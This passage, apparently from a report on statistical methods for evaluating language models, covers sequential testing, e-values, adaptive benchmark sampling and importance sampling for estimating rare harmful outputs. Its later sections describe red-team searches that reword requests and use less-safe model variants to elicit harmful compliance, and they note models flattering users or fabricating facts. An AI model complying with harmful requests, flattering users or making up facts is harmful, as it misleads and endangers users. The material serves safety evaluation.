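Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, separate claims about average performance from claims about every possible input. They prove that a finite test can support the first kind, even when the tester wants an average for each of several environments, such as different groups of customers. The tester draws prompts from one shared mixture and reweights the scores for each environment. The number of queries needed is at most proportional to

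(1 + *V*) × log(number of environments/allowed chance of error)/margin².

*V* measures how much the environments differ. If they are identical, *V* is zero, and adding environments barely increases the number of responses needed. If ten environments have no prompts in common, 1 + *V* is 10, and sharing prompts does not reduce the number of responses needed.

This result holds regardless of how the model works, but only if scores have a fixed range and the exact frequency of each prompt in each environment is known. A benchmark with fixed categories can meet these conditions, but a company about to release a chatbot usually can't, because it doesn't yet know what people will ask. The formula is also little help with rare failures, because 1/margin² is a million when the margin is 0.1 percentage points.

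Wu and colleagues prove that testing can fail to settle claims about every input, even for fairly simple programs. They consider a program that takes a string of *b* bits, and so has 2ᵇ possible inputs. A tester wants to count the inputs on which it fails. The program may be perfect, or it may fail on one unbroken run of inputs at an unknown position. If the tester's queries all miss that run, the tester can't tell the two cases apart.

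A program that takes 30-bit inputs has about 1.07 billion possible inputs. By the proof's counting argument, a tester with 268,000 queries can't reliably distinguish a perfect program from one that fails on 1,001 inputs. But if 268,000 random queries found no failures, the tester could still use the 3/*n* bound to show that failures are rare, with at most about 11 per million inputs, or about 12,000 in total.

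This impossibility result applies to promises such as "the model never reveals a customer's password". It doesn't undermine most language model evaluations, because they measure averages. The proof covers small logic circuits rather than language models, and it assumes that the tester knows nothing that would link the program's behaviour on different inputs.

Such a link can make a guarantee possible. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in a chosen set of positions is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows that a program computes some parity function, a program that computes the wrong one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering 20 random inputs correctly. Wu and colleagues prove no comparable property for neural networks, and they expect the impossibility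 result to extend to neural networks.

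## Can a tester stop early or ask only the most informative questions?

Every calculation so far assumes that the tester fixes the number of responses in advance. Checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they look clear makes it more likely that the tester will find a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose a developer compares two equally good models on 1,000 prompts, checks the results after every 100, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The developer has about a 19% chance of wrongly declaring one model better, rather than 5%.

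Each time the tester looks at the results, a large gap can appear by chance. Ten separate tests would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. The rate is lower for these ten looks because each one includes all the earlier responses.

| Equally spaced looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

The chance of a false positive keeps rising as the tester checks the results more often. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a tester who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually. The measured gap will also be too large on average, because the tester stops when random variation has widened it.

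Clinical trial researchers have long dealt with this problem by planning their looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one. With ten equally spaced looks, a threshold of 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. That threshold is only right for that schedule, and a tester who adds an eleventh look at the same threshold raises the rate above 5%.

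### Betting against a failure rate

A test based on betting lets the tester look as often as they like. Suppose a developer says that a model fails at most 1% of the time, and the tester suspects that the rate is 3%. The tester starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after every response by

probability of the result at a 3% rate / probability of the result at a 1% rate.

A failure multiplies the score by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and a pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the developer is right and the rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.9798 = 1, so the score stays the same on average. If the rate is below 1%, the score falls on average.

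Statisticians call a score like this an *e-value*, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the claim under test is true. If the claim is true, a running product of this kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The tester can therefore check after every response, reject the developer's claim if the score reaches 20, and keep the false positive rate at or below 5%.

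| Failures so far | Latest response at which the score can reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 17th |
| 4 | 72nd |
| 5 | 127th |
| 8 | 291st |
| 10 | 401st |

The betting test saves the most responses when the model is much worse than the tester feared. A fixed test of 262 responses that rejects the developer's claim if it finds six or more failures has a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true failure rate of 3%. The betting test needs about 260 responses on average if the true rate is 3%, which saves almost nothing, but only about 38 if the true rate is 10%. If the developer's claim is true, the score will probably never reach 20, so the tester has to set a maximum number of responses. With a maximum of 262, the betting test would miss a 3% rate more often than the fixed test does.

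This is partly because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it, which makes the real false positive rate about 3.5%. Brannath and Fischer (2026) prove in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that e-value tests and the adaptive designs used in clinical trials are formally equivalent. The trial designs aim to use the full 5%, while e-value tests usually give up some of it for flexibility. For example, if a test ends with a score of 12, another tester can continue from 12 later, even though no one planned the extra responses.

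The same method can also show that a failure rate is low. To rule out a 3% rate in favour of 1%, each pass multiplies the score by 1.02 and each failure divides it by 3. The score reaches 20 after 147 passes without a failure, compared with the 99 that a fixed test needs to rule out 3%. A tester could match the 99 by betting that the model never fails, but then one failure would reduce the score to zero and end the test. With the more cautious bet, each failure only adds 54 to the number of passes needed.

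A tester who can stop early still needs independent responses. Five failures on one bad prompt would multiply the score by 243, even though they might all come from a single weakness.

### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each response, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has its stated probability only if the number of responses was chosen in advance. To build a confidence sequence, the tester runs a separate betting test against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose scores are still below 20.

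Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. A simple version, which spreads each bet evenly over all the alternative rates, gives 65.2% to 90.7% after 80 passes in 100 responses, while the Wilson interval is 71.1% to 86.7%. The confidence sequence needs about 310 responses to become as narrow as the Wilson interval is at 100.

A confidence sequence is therefore a poor way to save responses when the aim is only a precise score. Measuring a rate near 80% to within 5 points takes about 810 responses with the simple confidence sequence, compared with 246 to 385 under the fixed plans described earlier. The method is much more useful when a decision depends on a threshold. If a company needs a model that passes more than half the time, the tester can stop after 20 passes in the first 25 responses, because that result rules out 50%.

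### Leaderboards that change after every run

A leaderboard is a test with repeated looks, because its maintainers publish a new ranking whenever they add results, and it also compares many pairs of models at once. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BB-EDGE, a method that keeps the chance of ever publishing any false claim that one model is better than another at 5%, across all pairs and all updates. For each pair, BB-EDGE keeps one evidence score for the first model being better and another for the second being better, and it updates both after every complete run of the benchmark.

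BB-EDGE was tested with ten open models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. After two full runs, or 26,380 responses, it had settled the order of 41 of the 45 pairs of models. The fastest alternative with the same guarantee needed six runs to do as well. Further runs helped little with the closest models, and three were still tied after 20 runs. Rankings from single runs differed only in the order of these three, and 9 of the 20 differed from the ranking based on all 20 runs.

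Other sequential methods can produce false rankings because they treat the questions as interchangeable. Suppose one model is better at algebra and another at geometry, but their averages are equal. A method that bets more on some questions than on others may wrongly rank the algebra model higher overall. BB-EDGE avoids this by betting on each block of questions in proportion to its share of the benchmark. A block can be a single question or a group of related responses, such as the turns of one conversation.

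Gao and colleagues checked for false rankings by splitting one model's 20 runs into two groups of ten and comparing the groups as if they came from different models. Any difference a method reported was false, and BB-EDGE reported fewer of them than an existing method designed for a stream of independent questions. BB-EDGE's guarantee depends on independence between blocks and between runs, which a tester can't confirm from the scores alone. The guarantee also covers only the questions in the benchmark, so two models BB-EDGE has ranked could change places on new questions.

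### Audits that follow the failures

Many testers look for weaknesses instead of measuring average performance, and they use each result to choose the next question. An auditor who sees two wrong answers about chemistry will ask more chemistry questions. These responses can't show how often the model fails overall, but a test based on betting can still use them as valid evidence that a weakness exists.

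In the method of Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, the auditor tests the claim that a model reaches a required score in every group that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. Before each response, the auditor picks a group and bets that the model falls short there. The auditor can switch groups at any time, because the claim covers all of them.

A large weakness takes few responses to establish. Suppose the required pass rate is 83% and the auditor bets on a group where the model passes 58% of the time. Each failure multiplies the score by about 2.5 (0.42/0.17), and each pass multiplies it by about 0.7 (0.58/0.83). The score reaches 20 after about 20 responses on average. In simulations based on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, an auditor who already knew which group was weak needed 15 to 25 responses.

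Auditors needed more responses when they had to find the weak group themselves. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An automated auditor that learned from earlier results soon concentrated on the worst categories, even though it was not given the categories.

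Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that the auditor would have found a weakness if there had been one. A model passes if the method rejects the auditor's own claim that the search will find a weak group within a set budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the budget runs out. In their simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan frequently passed models that did have a weak group.

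### How optstop decides when to stop

A tester may plan to collect ten responses to each of 200 prompts when far fewer would give nearly the same score. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free Python package from the UK AI Security Institute that monitors the results and ends parts of the test once they are precise enough.

It has two stopping rules. The precision rule ends the test when the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. With a width of 0.05, for example, the estimate is within 2.5 percentage points of the true value, with 97% probability by default. The stabilisation rule ends the test when the interval has almost stopped narrowing, even if it is still wider than the target. This saves the tester from collecting hundreds of responses that would barely change the result.

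Optstop applies the rules at two levels. It can stop repeating a single prompt once the model's behaviour on that prompt is clear. It can also end the test for a whole group, usually one model on one set of tasks, and skip any remaining prompts. The group estimate comes from a hierarchical Bayesian model, which uses responses to the other prompts when estimating results for prompts with few responses.

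Stopping early is especially risky when a model rarely succeeds. If a model completes a dangerous task once in 200 attempts, a short run of failures could look like a precise measurement of zero. So when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, and applies a stricter version of the stabilisation rule.

The extra caution doesn't apply when the success rate is near 100%, so a safety tester who scores each safe response as a success gets no extra protection against missing a rare harmful one. Scoring harmful responses as 1 and safe responses as 0 solves this.

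### What optstop saved

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass/fail, a 0 to 10 rating and a continuous score) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 prompts, with ten responses per prompt. Pilditch collected all the planned responses while optstop recorded when it would have stopped, so the score at the stopping point and the full score came from the same run. Stopping early would have avoided collecting between 57% and 97% of the responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two scores differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

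| Kind of score | Responses saved | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 59% to 84% | 73% |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 57% to 92% | 75% |
| Continuous | 93% to 97% | 95% |

These percentages depend heavily on how many responses the original plan included. All three pass/fail tests continued until every prompt had at least one response. The test with the largest saving stopped after 318 of 2,000 planned responses, and the one with the smallest stopped after 815 of 1,980. If the plan had been one response per prompt, optstop would have saved nothing in these three tests.

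In a smaller trial in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, with 100 prompts and five responses to each, optstop saved 52% of the responses on one pass/fail benchmark and 46% on another. The paper says that leaner designs may save less, but that skipping even a few long agent runs can be worthwhile. If each run of a long office task costs $17.79, skipping 50 runs would save about $890.

The continuous tests stopped after 54 to 142 responses, before reaching all 200 prompts. If the easy prompts came first, the score at that point would be too high, so a tester should turn on shuffling, which is off by default in the institute's evaluation software.

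The extra caution wasn't tested in the nine settings, because their lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated pass/fail data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the extra caution, optstop stopped after 120 responses and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, optstop continued to 910 responses and estimated 0.8%.

This is good evidence that the mechanism can help, but the simulation turned it on for any estimate below 10%, while the released package turns it on only below 1%. With the package's setting, an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it. A tester who expects rare successes should probably raise the threshold.

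### Whether optstop's intervals carry a guarantee

Optstop checks its intervals repeatedly, but this is less risky than testing until a difference becomes significant. It stops when the interval is narrow enough, regardless of which side the result favours, so luck has less influence on when the test ends. Luck matters most for scores near 0 or 100%, where a run of identical results can make the interval narrow too soon.

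Pilditch defends the repeated checks with the stopping rule principle. In Bayesian statistics, the conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't matter. This is true if the reader accepts the prior and the statistical model, but it doesn't guarantee that 97% of the intervals will contain the true rate whatever that rate is. A confidence sequence does give a guarantee of this kind. Pilditch acknowledges that the principle also doesn't strictly cover optstop's rule for single prompts, because the prior there changes with the data.

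Pilditch replayed the pass/fail and continuous tests in 15 different orders, and the stopped interval contained the full-run estimate all 90 times. This shows that stopping early changed the estimates little. It doesn't show that either estimate was close to the true rate, because the full run includes the responses in the stopped run, so the two estimates tend to err in the same direction.

In a separate simulation with known pass rates and no early stopping, Pilditch found that nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. A likely reason is that the intervals leave out the variance from the choice of prompts. Optstop estimates the average pass rate over the prompts it has tested, while the simulation measured how often the intervals contained the average for the population those prompts came from. Under the simulation's settings, the choice of prompts and random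 variation in the responses contributed equally to the error, so a nominal 94% interval that allowed only for variation in the responses would contain the population rate 82% of the time.

The difference matters for any claim about new prompts. With a prompt variance of 0.18, which was typical of the LeetCode problems discussed earlier, 200 prompts can't give a 97% interval narrower than 13 points, however many times the model answers them. Optstop could still report a width of 5 points for the same prompts.

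Optstop is therefore a sensible way to avoid unnecessary repeats on a fixed set of prompts. A tester who wants to claim that one model is better than another, or that a failure rate is below a limit, should use a planned test or an e-value instead. The institute suggests trying optstop on a completed evaluation, then in shadow mode, before turning on live stopping. Shadow mode runs the full test and reports what early stopping would have saved.

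### Choosing the most informative questions

A tester can also use fewer responses by choosing questions more carefully. If every earlier model passed a question, a new model will probably pass it too, so the tester will learn little from its answer.

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for examinations, makes this idea precise. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and in a common version the chance of a pass is

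1/(1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty))).

A question's discrimination measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The question's information about a model's ability is discrimination² × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of passing. If two questions have the same discrimination, one that the model has a 50% chance of passing gives about five times as much information as one it has a 95% chance of passing. An adaptive test updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer and then picks the question that gives the most information at that estimate.

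Pilditch cites a method of this kind that reduces the number of questions by up to 90%. But the tester first needs to know how difficult each question is, usually from the results of many earlier models, and a new safety test has no such results. The theory can also give misleading results when a model has an unusual pattern of strengths, such as passing hard questions and failing easy ones.

A tester can choose which prompts to repeat without results from earlier models. Longjohn and colleagues used the results so far to pick the prompt whose next response should reduce uncertainty the most. In one test, they compared two models' answers to 80 prompts and estimated how many prompts would lead a judge to prefer the first model at least 75% of the time. Choosing prompts this way reduced uncertainty faster than taking them in turn. The estimate was fairly stable after an average of 35 responses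 per prompt, while the ordinary method's estimate was still falling at 50.

In their refusal test, described earlier, the same approach had no significant advantage, because there were few uncertain prompts on which to concentrate.

### Factorized Active Querying

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) introduces Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), a method that estimates a new model's score on an entire benchmark from its answers to a small part of it. FAQ uses older models' records to choose the questions but does not rely on those records being right.

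FAQ first fits a statistical model to a table of which older models passed which questions. It gives each model several abilities, instead of the single ability in basic item response theory, and gives each question a matching set of requirements. Its estimate of a new model's abilities starts at the average of the older models' abilities. After each answer, FAQ updates this estimate and its predictions for every question.

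FAQ then draws the next question at random, with unequal probabilities. Early on, it favours questions that will improve its estimate of the model's abilities. Later, it favours questions with uncertain answers, weighting each by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted chance of a pass. By that rule alone, a question with a 50% chance is 2.3 times as likely to be drawn as one with a 95% chance. FAQ also spreads a small share of the probability, typically 5%, evenly over all the questions.

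A plain average of the answers would be biased, because FAQ deliberately asks more of some questions than others. To correct for this, each answer produces an estimate of the full score:

average prediction + (result − prediction)/(number of questions × probability of choosing this one).

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the model's predicted chance of passing a question averages 70%. FAQ selects a question with a predicted pass chance of 90%, which had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being selected. If the model passes, the estimate is 0.7 + 0.1/0.5, or 90%, where 0.5 is 1,000 × 1/2,000. If it fails, the estimate is 0.7 − 0.9/0.5, or −110%. A single estimate can be impossible, as −110% is, but FAQ averages hundreds of them.

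The estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor. When the formula is averaged over all the questions FAQ might have chosen, the selection probabilities cancel. This leaves the average prediction, plus the average result, minus the average prediction, which equals the average result. Poor predictions do make the individual corrections larger and the interval wider.

### How much FAQ saves

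Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on the recorded answers of about 4,400 models, using the older half as the history and the newer half as the test. One benchmark was MMLU-Pro, and the other combined five benchmarks with about 9,500 questions. With a complete history, uniform sampling needed four to five times as many questions to match FAQ's precision. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions chosen by FAQ gave the same precision as 7,515 chosen uniformly. The strongest alternative method in each case needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions as FAQ.

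The fivefold figure is probably too high. The paper's formula for uniform sampling includes each question with a fixed probability, then divides the number of passes by the planned number of questions instead of the number actually asked. Chance variation in how many questions are asked therefore adds to the error, giving a variance of about *p*/*n* instead of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a model that passes 30% of the questions, an ordinary average would need only 70% as many responses for the same precision, which would reduce a fivefold saving to 3.5-fold.

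The FAQ intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, falling short by less than 1 percentage point at the smallest budgets. This was also true for the newest models, which differed most from the historical data. If a new model has unfamiliar strengths, the intervals should be less precise but still valid.

FAQ also saved less when the history was sparse. It still clearly beat the alternatives when the table was 12% full. At 0.1%, it had a small advantage at most budgets but lost it at the two largest, probably because it relied too much on poor predictions. When the benchmark had no history, Wu and colleagues borrowed information from MMLU-Pro by comparing the text of the questions. The best saving was then a factor of 1.32 over their version of uniform sampling. For a model that passes 30% of the time, that saving would disappear if FAQ were compared with an ordinary average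 instead.

The intervals rely on a normal approximation, so they need a reasonably large number of questions to be valid. A standard method without that approximation gave a margin of 157 percentage points either way with 1,200 questions, which is useless for a score between 0 and 100%. The intervals also treat the model's answer to each question as fixed, so they don't account for response variance or uncertainty about new questions.

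FAQ needs a large table of earlier results, so it best suits organisations that test many models on the same benchmark. At 5.6 cents per response, using 1,500 questions instead of 7,515 saves $337 per model, or about $210 with the correction for a model that passes 30%. If setting up FAQ takes a $4,000 week of engineering, the savings cover that cost after 12 to 19 models. Tuning FAQ also takes extra responses from other models, which would raise that number.

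### When random questions work just as well

FAQ fixes the number of questions in advance, so its intervals may be invalid if the tester watches them and stops when they look narrow enough. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines FAQ's predictions with confidence sequences, so that a tester can choose questions adaptively and stop at any time. In its simulations with 500 questions, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes reached the target interval width sooner than the adaptive rules did.

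A betting test has to keep its evidence score from falling below zero, whatever the model answers. If a question had a very small chance of being selected, the correction for its answer is very large, so a big bet could push the score below zero. The tester therefore has to make small bets on every question, which slows the whole test.

By Hsu and Shekhar's formula, the largest safe bet against a candidate score of 50% is 0.67 when all questions are equally likely. When FAQ reserves 5% for uniform choice, the least likely question can have as little as a twentieth of its equal share. At that minimum, the largest safe bet falls to 0.05, which is 14 times smaller, and better-chosen questions have to make up for the difference.

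The intervals also narrowed more slowly when the simulated new model differed substantially from the older ones, because the predictions were poorer. Hsu and Shekhar also tried a confidence sequence that uses the predictions directly in a likelihood ratio, as in the 1% against 3% example. It was usually faster when the predictions were exactly right, but its performance dropped more when they were wrong.

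Adaptive selection also helps little when the outcomes of all the questions are about equally uncertain. If a model has roughly a 95% chance of passing each question, no question is much more informative than the others.

No selection rule was best in every simulation, but uniform sampling with the simpler betting method was competitive in all of them. The paper is a preliminary version and its simulations used artificial data, so its results don't refute FAQ's savings on real benchmarks when the number of questions is fixed in advance. For a tester who wants to be able to stop at any time, choosing questions at random is the sensible starting point because it requires no past results or predictions.

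## How much does a better search for rare failures save, and when does building it pay?

*Plain sampling* means drawing responses from the tested model on the original prompts. By the 100/*p* rule, it takes ten million responses to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%, and only about 100 of those responses will be failures. A tester can instead make failures more common during the test and correct the estimate afterwards. In published tests, the reduction in the number of responses needed has ranged from none to more than a thousandfold, but these methods take work to build.

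### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

A single harmful response proves that a model can produce one. That may be all a developer needs to start fixing the fault, but it gives almost no information about how often the fault occurs. Suppose a tester rewords a request thousands of times, keeps the rewordings that bring the model closest to complying, and gets 40 harmful responses in the last 200. That 20% rate applies only to the wordings the search selected, and ordinary users might see the failure once in a million requests.

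A search that finds nothing doesn't bound the rate either, because the 3/*n* bound holds only for random draws from the conditions the tester cares about. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability, and that what works for one search method may not work for another. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimation, which measures how often rare outputs occur, from exploration, which studies what they look like.

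An aimed search can still give a correct rate if the tester knows how much more likely the search made each response.

### How importance sampling recovers the rate

*Importance sampling* draws responses from a second source where failures are common, then gives each one a weight to undo the change. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the tested model produces response *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the second source, the sampler, produces it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is the sum of *p*(*x*)*h*(*x*) over all possible responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

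failure rate = sum of *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

This is the average of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) × *h*(*x*) over responses from the sampler. To estimate it, the tester draws *n* responses from the sampler, adds up the weights *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of the failures, and divides by *n*. The estimate is correct on average as long as the sampler can produce every failure that the tested model can.

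Suppose a customer service model leaks personal data in 1 response in 10,000. It leaks an address in 8 responses per 100,000 and a phone number in 2 per 100,000. The table compares two samplers that each produce a leak in half of their responses.

| | Address | Phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.008% | 0.002% |
| Balanced sampler | 40% | 10% |
| Weight with the balanced sampler | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
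| Lopsided sampler | 0.01% | 49.99% |
| Weight with the lopsided sampler | 0.8 | 0.00004 |

With the balanced sampler, 1,000 responses contain about 500 leaks, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimated leak rate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, which is the correct 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is 3.2% of the rate, and plain sampling would need ten million responses to match that. The *speed-up factor* is the number of plain responses divided by the number the better method needs for the same precision, which here is 10,000.

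The lopsided sampler also produces about 500 leaks, but in 90% of tests none of the 1,000 responses contains an address. The estimate is then 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. If one address turns up, its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to 82 in 100,000, about eight times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over many tests, but a single test of this size is unlikely to come close. In the long run, the speed-up factor is only 1.6.

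A tester who saw no addresses would have no warning of the problem, because all the observed weights would be nearly equal and the calculated standard error would again be about 3%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If *r* is the share of the sampler's responses that are failures,

relative error = √((1 − *r* + weight spread)/(*r* × *n*)),

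where the weight spread is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. The spread is 0 for the balanced sampler and about 3,200 for the lopsided one. The ideal sampler would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the tested model, and would have no error at all. But building it exactly would require knowing the failure rate already.

Weights are harder to keep equal when responses are long, because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the tested model is 5% more likely than the sampler to choose each of 200 tokens, the response's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

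### From single tokens to harmful responses

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran an early test on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings, such as sequences of English words or Python code, to three very small models. For each of hundreds of tokens, they estimated how often the model would rank that token first. They knew the true rates, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, from running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of string.

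Each method had a budget of 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of the tokens even once. Importance sampling, with a sampler that favoured inputs likely to produce the token, gave the best estimates. Activation extrapolation also beat plain sampling. It fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and uses the distribution's tail to estimate how likely the rare outcome is. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it can give an estimate even when the search finds no example of the failure, in which case importance sampling will probably return zero.

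In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole harmful responses. They first showed how much a single response can miss by sending 313 harmful requests to five open models, without tricks to get around refusals, and having a judge model score the responses.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response: one response each | Requests with a harmful response: 10,000 responses each |
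|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% is the share of requests that got at least one harmful response, not the share of responses that were harmful. A request that fails on average once in 10,000 responses has a 63% chance of being in that group. The single responses were sampled at temperature 0 and the repeated ones at temperature 1, which may explain a little of the difference.

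With this many responses, even rare false alarms by the judge could have a large effect. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe response in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if the model never failed. But the actual judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If its false alarm rate was similar for every model, false alarms can explain only a small part of Llama's 74%.

Angell and colleagues estimated each request's failure probability by sampling from a less safe variant of the tested model. The most unsafe variant isn't the best choice, because its responses are so unlike the tested model's that the weights vary too much. They chose the variant's settings on 10% of the requests and kept them for the rest. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain responses but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. In a separate test, the method estimated how often two models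 flattered users or made up facts, and it saved the most where these failures were rare.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. One failure in 10,000 plain responses gives a 95% interval for the failure rate from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800, so agreement with that result is only weak evidence that the method is accurate. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no failures in 10,000 plain responses from the comparison, yet the method also produced estimates as low as 5 in a trillion. The experiment can't show whether such a low estimate is right or whether the sampler missed the main way the model fails.

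Errors were much larger in an outside test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 responses. For requests in three categories, the average of five estimates differed from the rate measured in 10,000 plain responses by 31%, 44% and 129%. The average of five plain runs of the same size would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%.

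This probably happened because the sampler had not made failures more common. On disinformation, it produced harmful responses 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the tested model. Plain sampling also works fairly well at these rates, which ran from 0.25% to 3.8%, so there was less to gain. Still, the result shows that building the method can leave a tester worse off.

### When failures cluster on a few inputs

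Importance sampling can also change which prompts the tester uses, without changing the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* did this with nine templates for school mathematics problems, each producing about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers. Three models answered each version several times, and the majority answer counted as the model's answer.

The failures clustered on a few values. On one template, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. On another, 86% of the failures by Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from versions where the recipe had a ratio with one cup of water, because the model unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons.

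The study used the cross-entropy method to learn which values to favour. The tester starts by choosing all values equally often, notes which ones appear in the failures, and chooses those more often in the next round. After ten rounds, the tester draws mostly from the learned distribution and partly from the original one. This mixture limits the weights, so if 10% of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

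The largest saving was a factor of 156. The table shows this case and some others, all with 10% of draws taken from the original distribution. Its failure rates are for majority votes of 16 answers.

| Model and template | Failure rate | Saving with votes of 4 | Votes of 8 | Votes of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 0.10% | 1.1 | 2.8 | 156.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 0 | 0.06% | 3.7 | 6.5 | 16.4 |
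| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 2 | 0.34% | 2.5 | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 4 | 4.5% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 2.6% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the 17 pairs of model and template with results at the largest vote, the median saving was 4.6. Voting removes random errors and leaves those a model makes consistently, which are the ones the method can learn to find. The template that gave a saving of 156 with votes of 16 gave almost none with votes of 4. According to the paper, the method will probably work less well without voting, which is how most people use a model.

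These figures include the learning runs, so they are fairer than a comparison of the final stage alone. But the study tried several sizes for the learning stage and reported the savings from the best combinations, so a tester who has to choose a size in advance may save less.

The method also needs some failures to learn from, and a round with none leaves the distribution unchanged. The study left out nine of its 27 model-template pairs because 100,000 versions had produced no failures. The paper has "five nines" in its title, which allows 1 failure in 100,000, but the lowest rate it measured was well above that, at about 1.7 in 10,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, even the largest learning round, with 100,000 draws, would start with about one failure.

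### Extending a straight line

*Logit path extrapolation* (May 2026) mixes the tested model with a less safe variant in different proportions. The tester measures how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, using only mixtures that comply often enough to observe. On a logarithmic scale, the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the tested model's share rises. The tester fits this line and extends it to a 100% share to estimate the compliance rate of the tested model alone.

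In a test on Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than plain sampling to separate harmful requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 responses from those it never complied with. It also beat importance sampling. The model had previously refused all of these requests 100 times in a row. Because the test measured how well the estimates separated the two groups, a tester could rely on the factor of 30 more when choosing which requests deserve attention than when estimating the rate itself.

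The straight line is an unproven empirical pattern, and it held only where compliance was below 50%. A small bend can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the rate is 1 in 100 when the tested model makes up 70% of the mixture, and the line predicts 1 in 3,200 for the tested model alone. If the true curve were 40% steeper over that last stretch, the rate would be 1 in 12,600. Collecting more responses would measure the line more precisely but wouldn't correct this error.

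A more serious objection is that the less safe variant may fail in different ways from the tested model. Suppose the tested model calls a user a buffoon once in 100,000 responses and a numbskull once in a million. If the variant says "numbskull" constantly and "buffoon" hardly ever, the line will track only "numbskull", and the tester will estimate about one insult per million responses when the true rate is 11 per million.

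Importance sampling has the same weakness, as the leaked addresses showed. But it might draw a failure of the missing kind, whose very large weight would be a warning sign that extrapolation doesn't provide.

### Reaching a failure in stages

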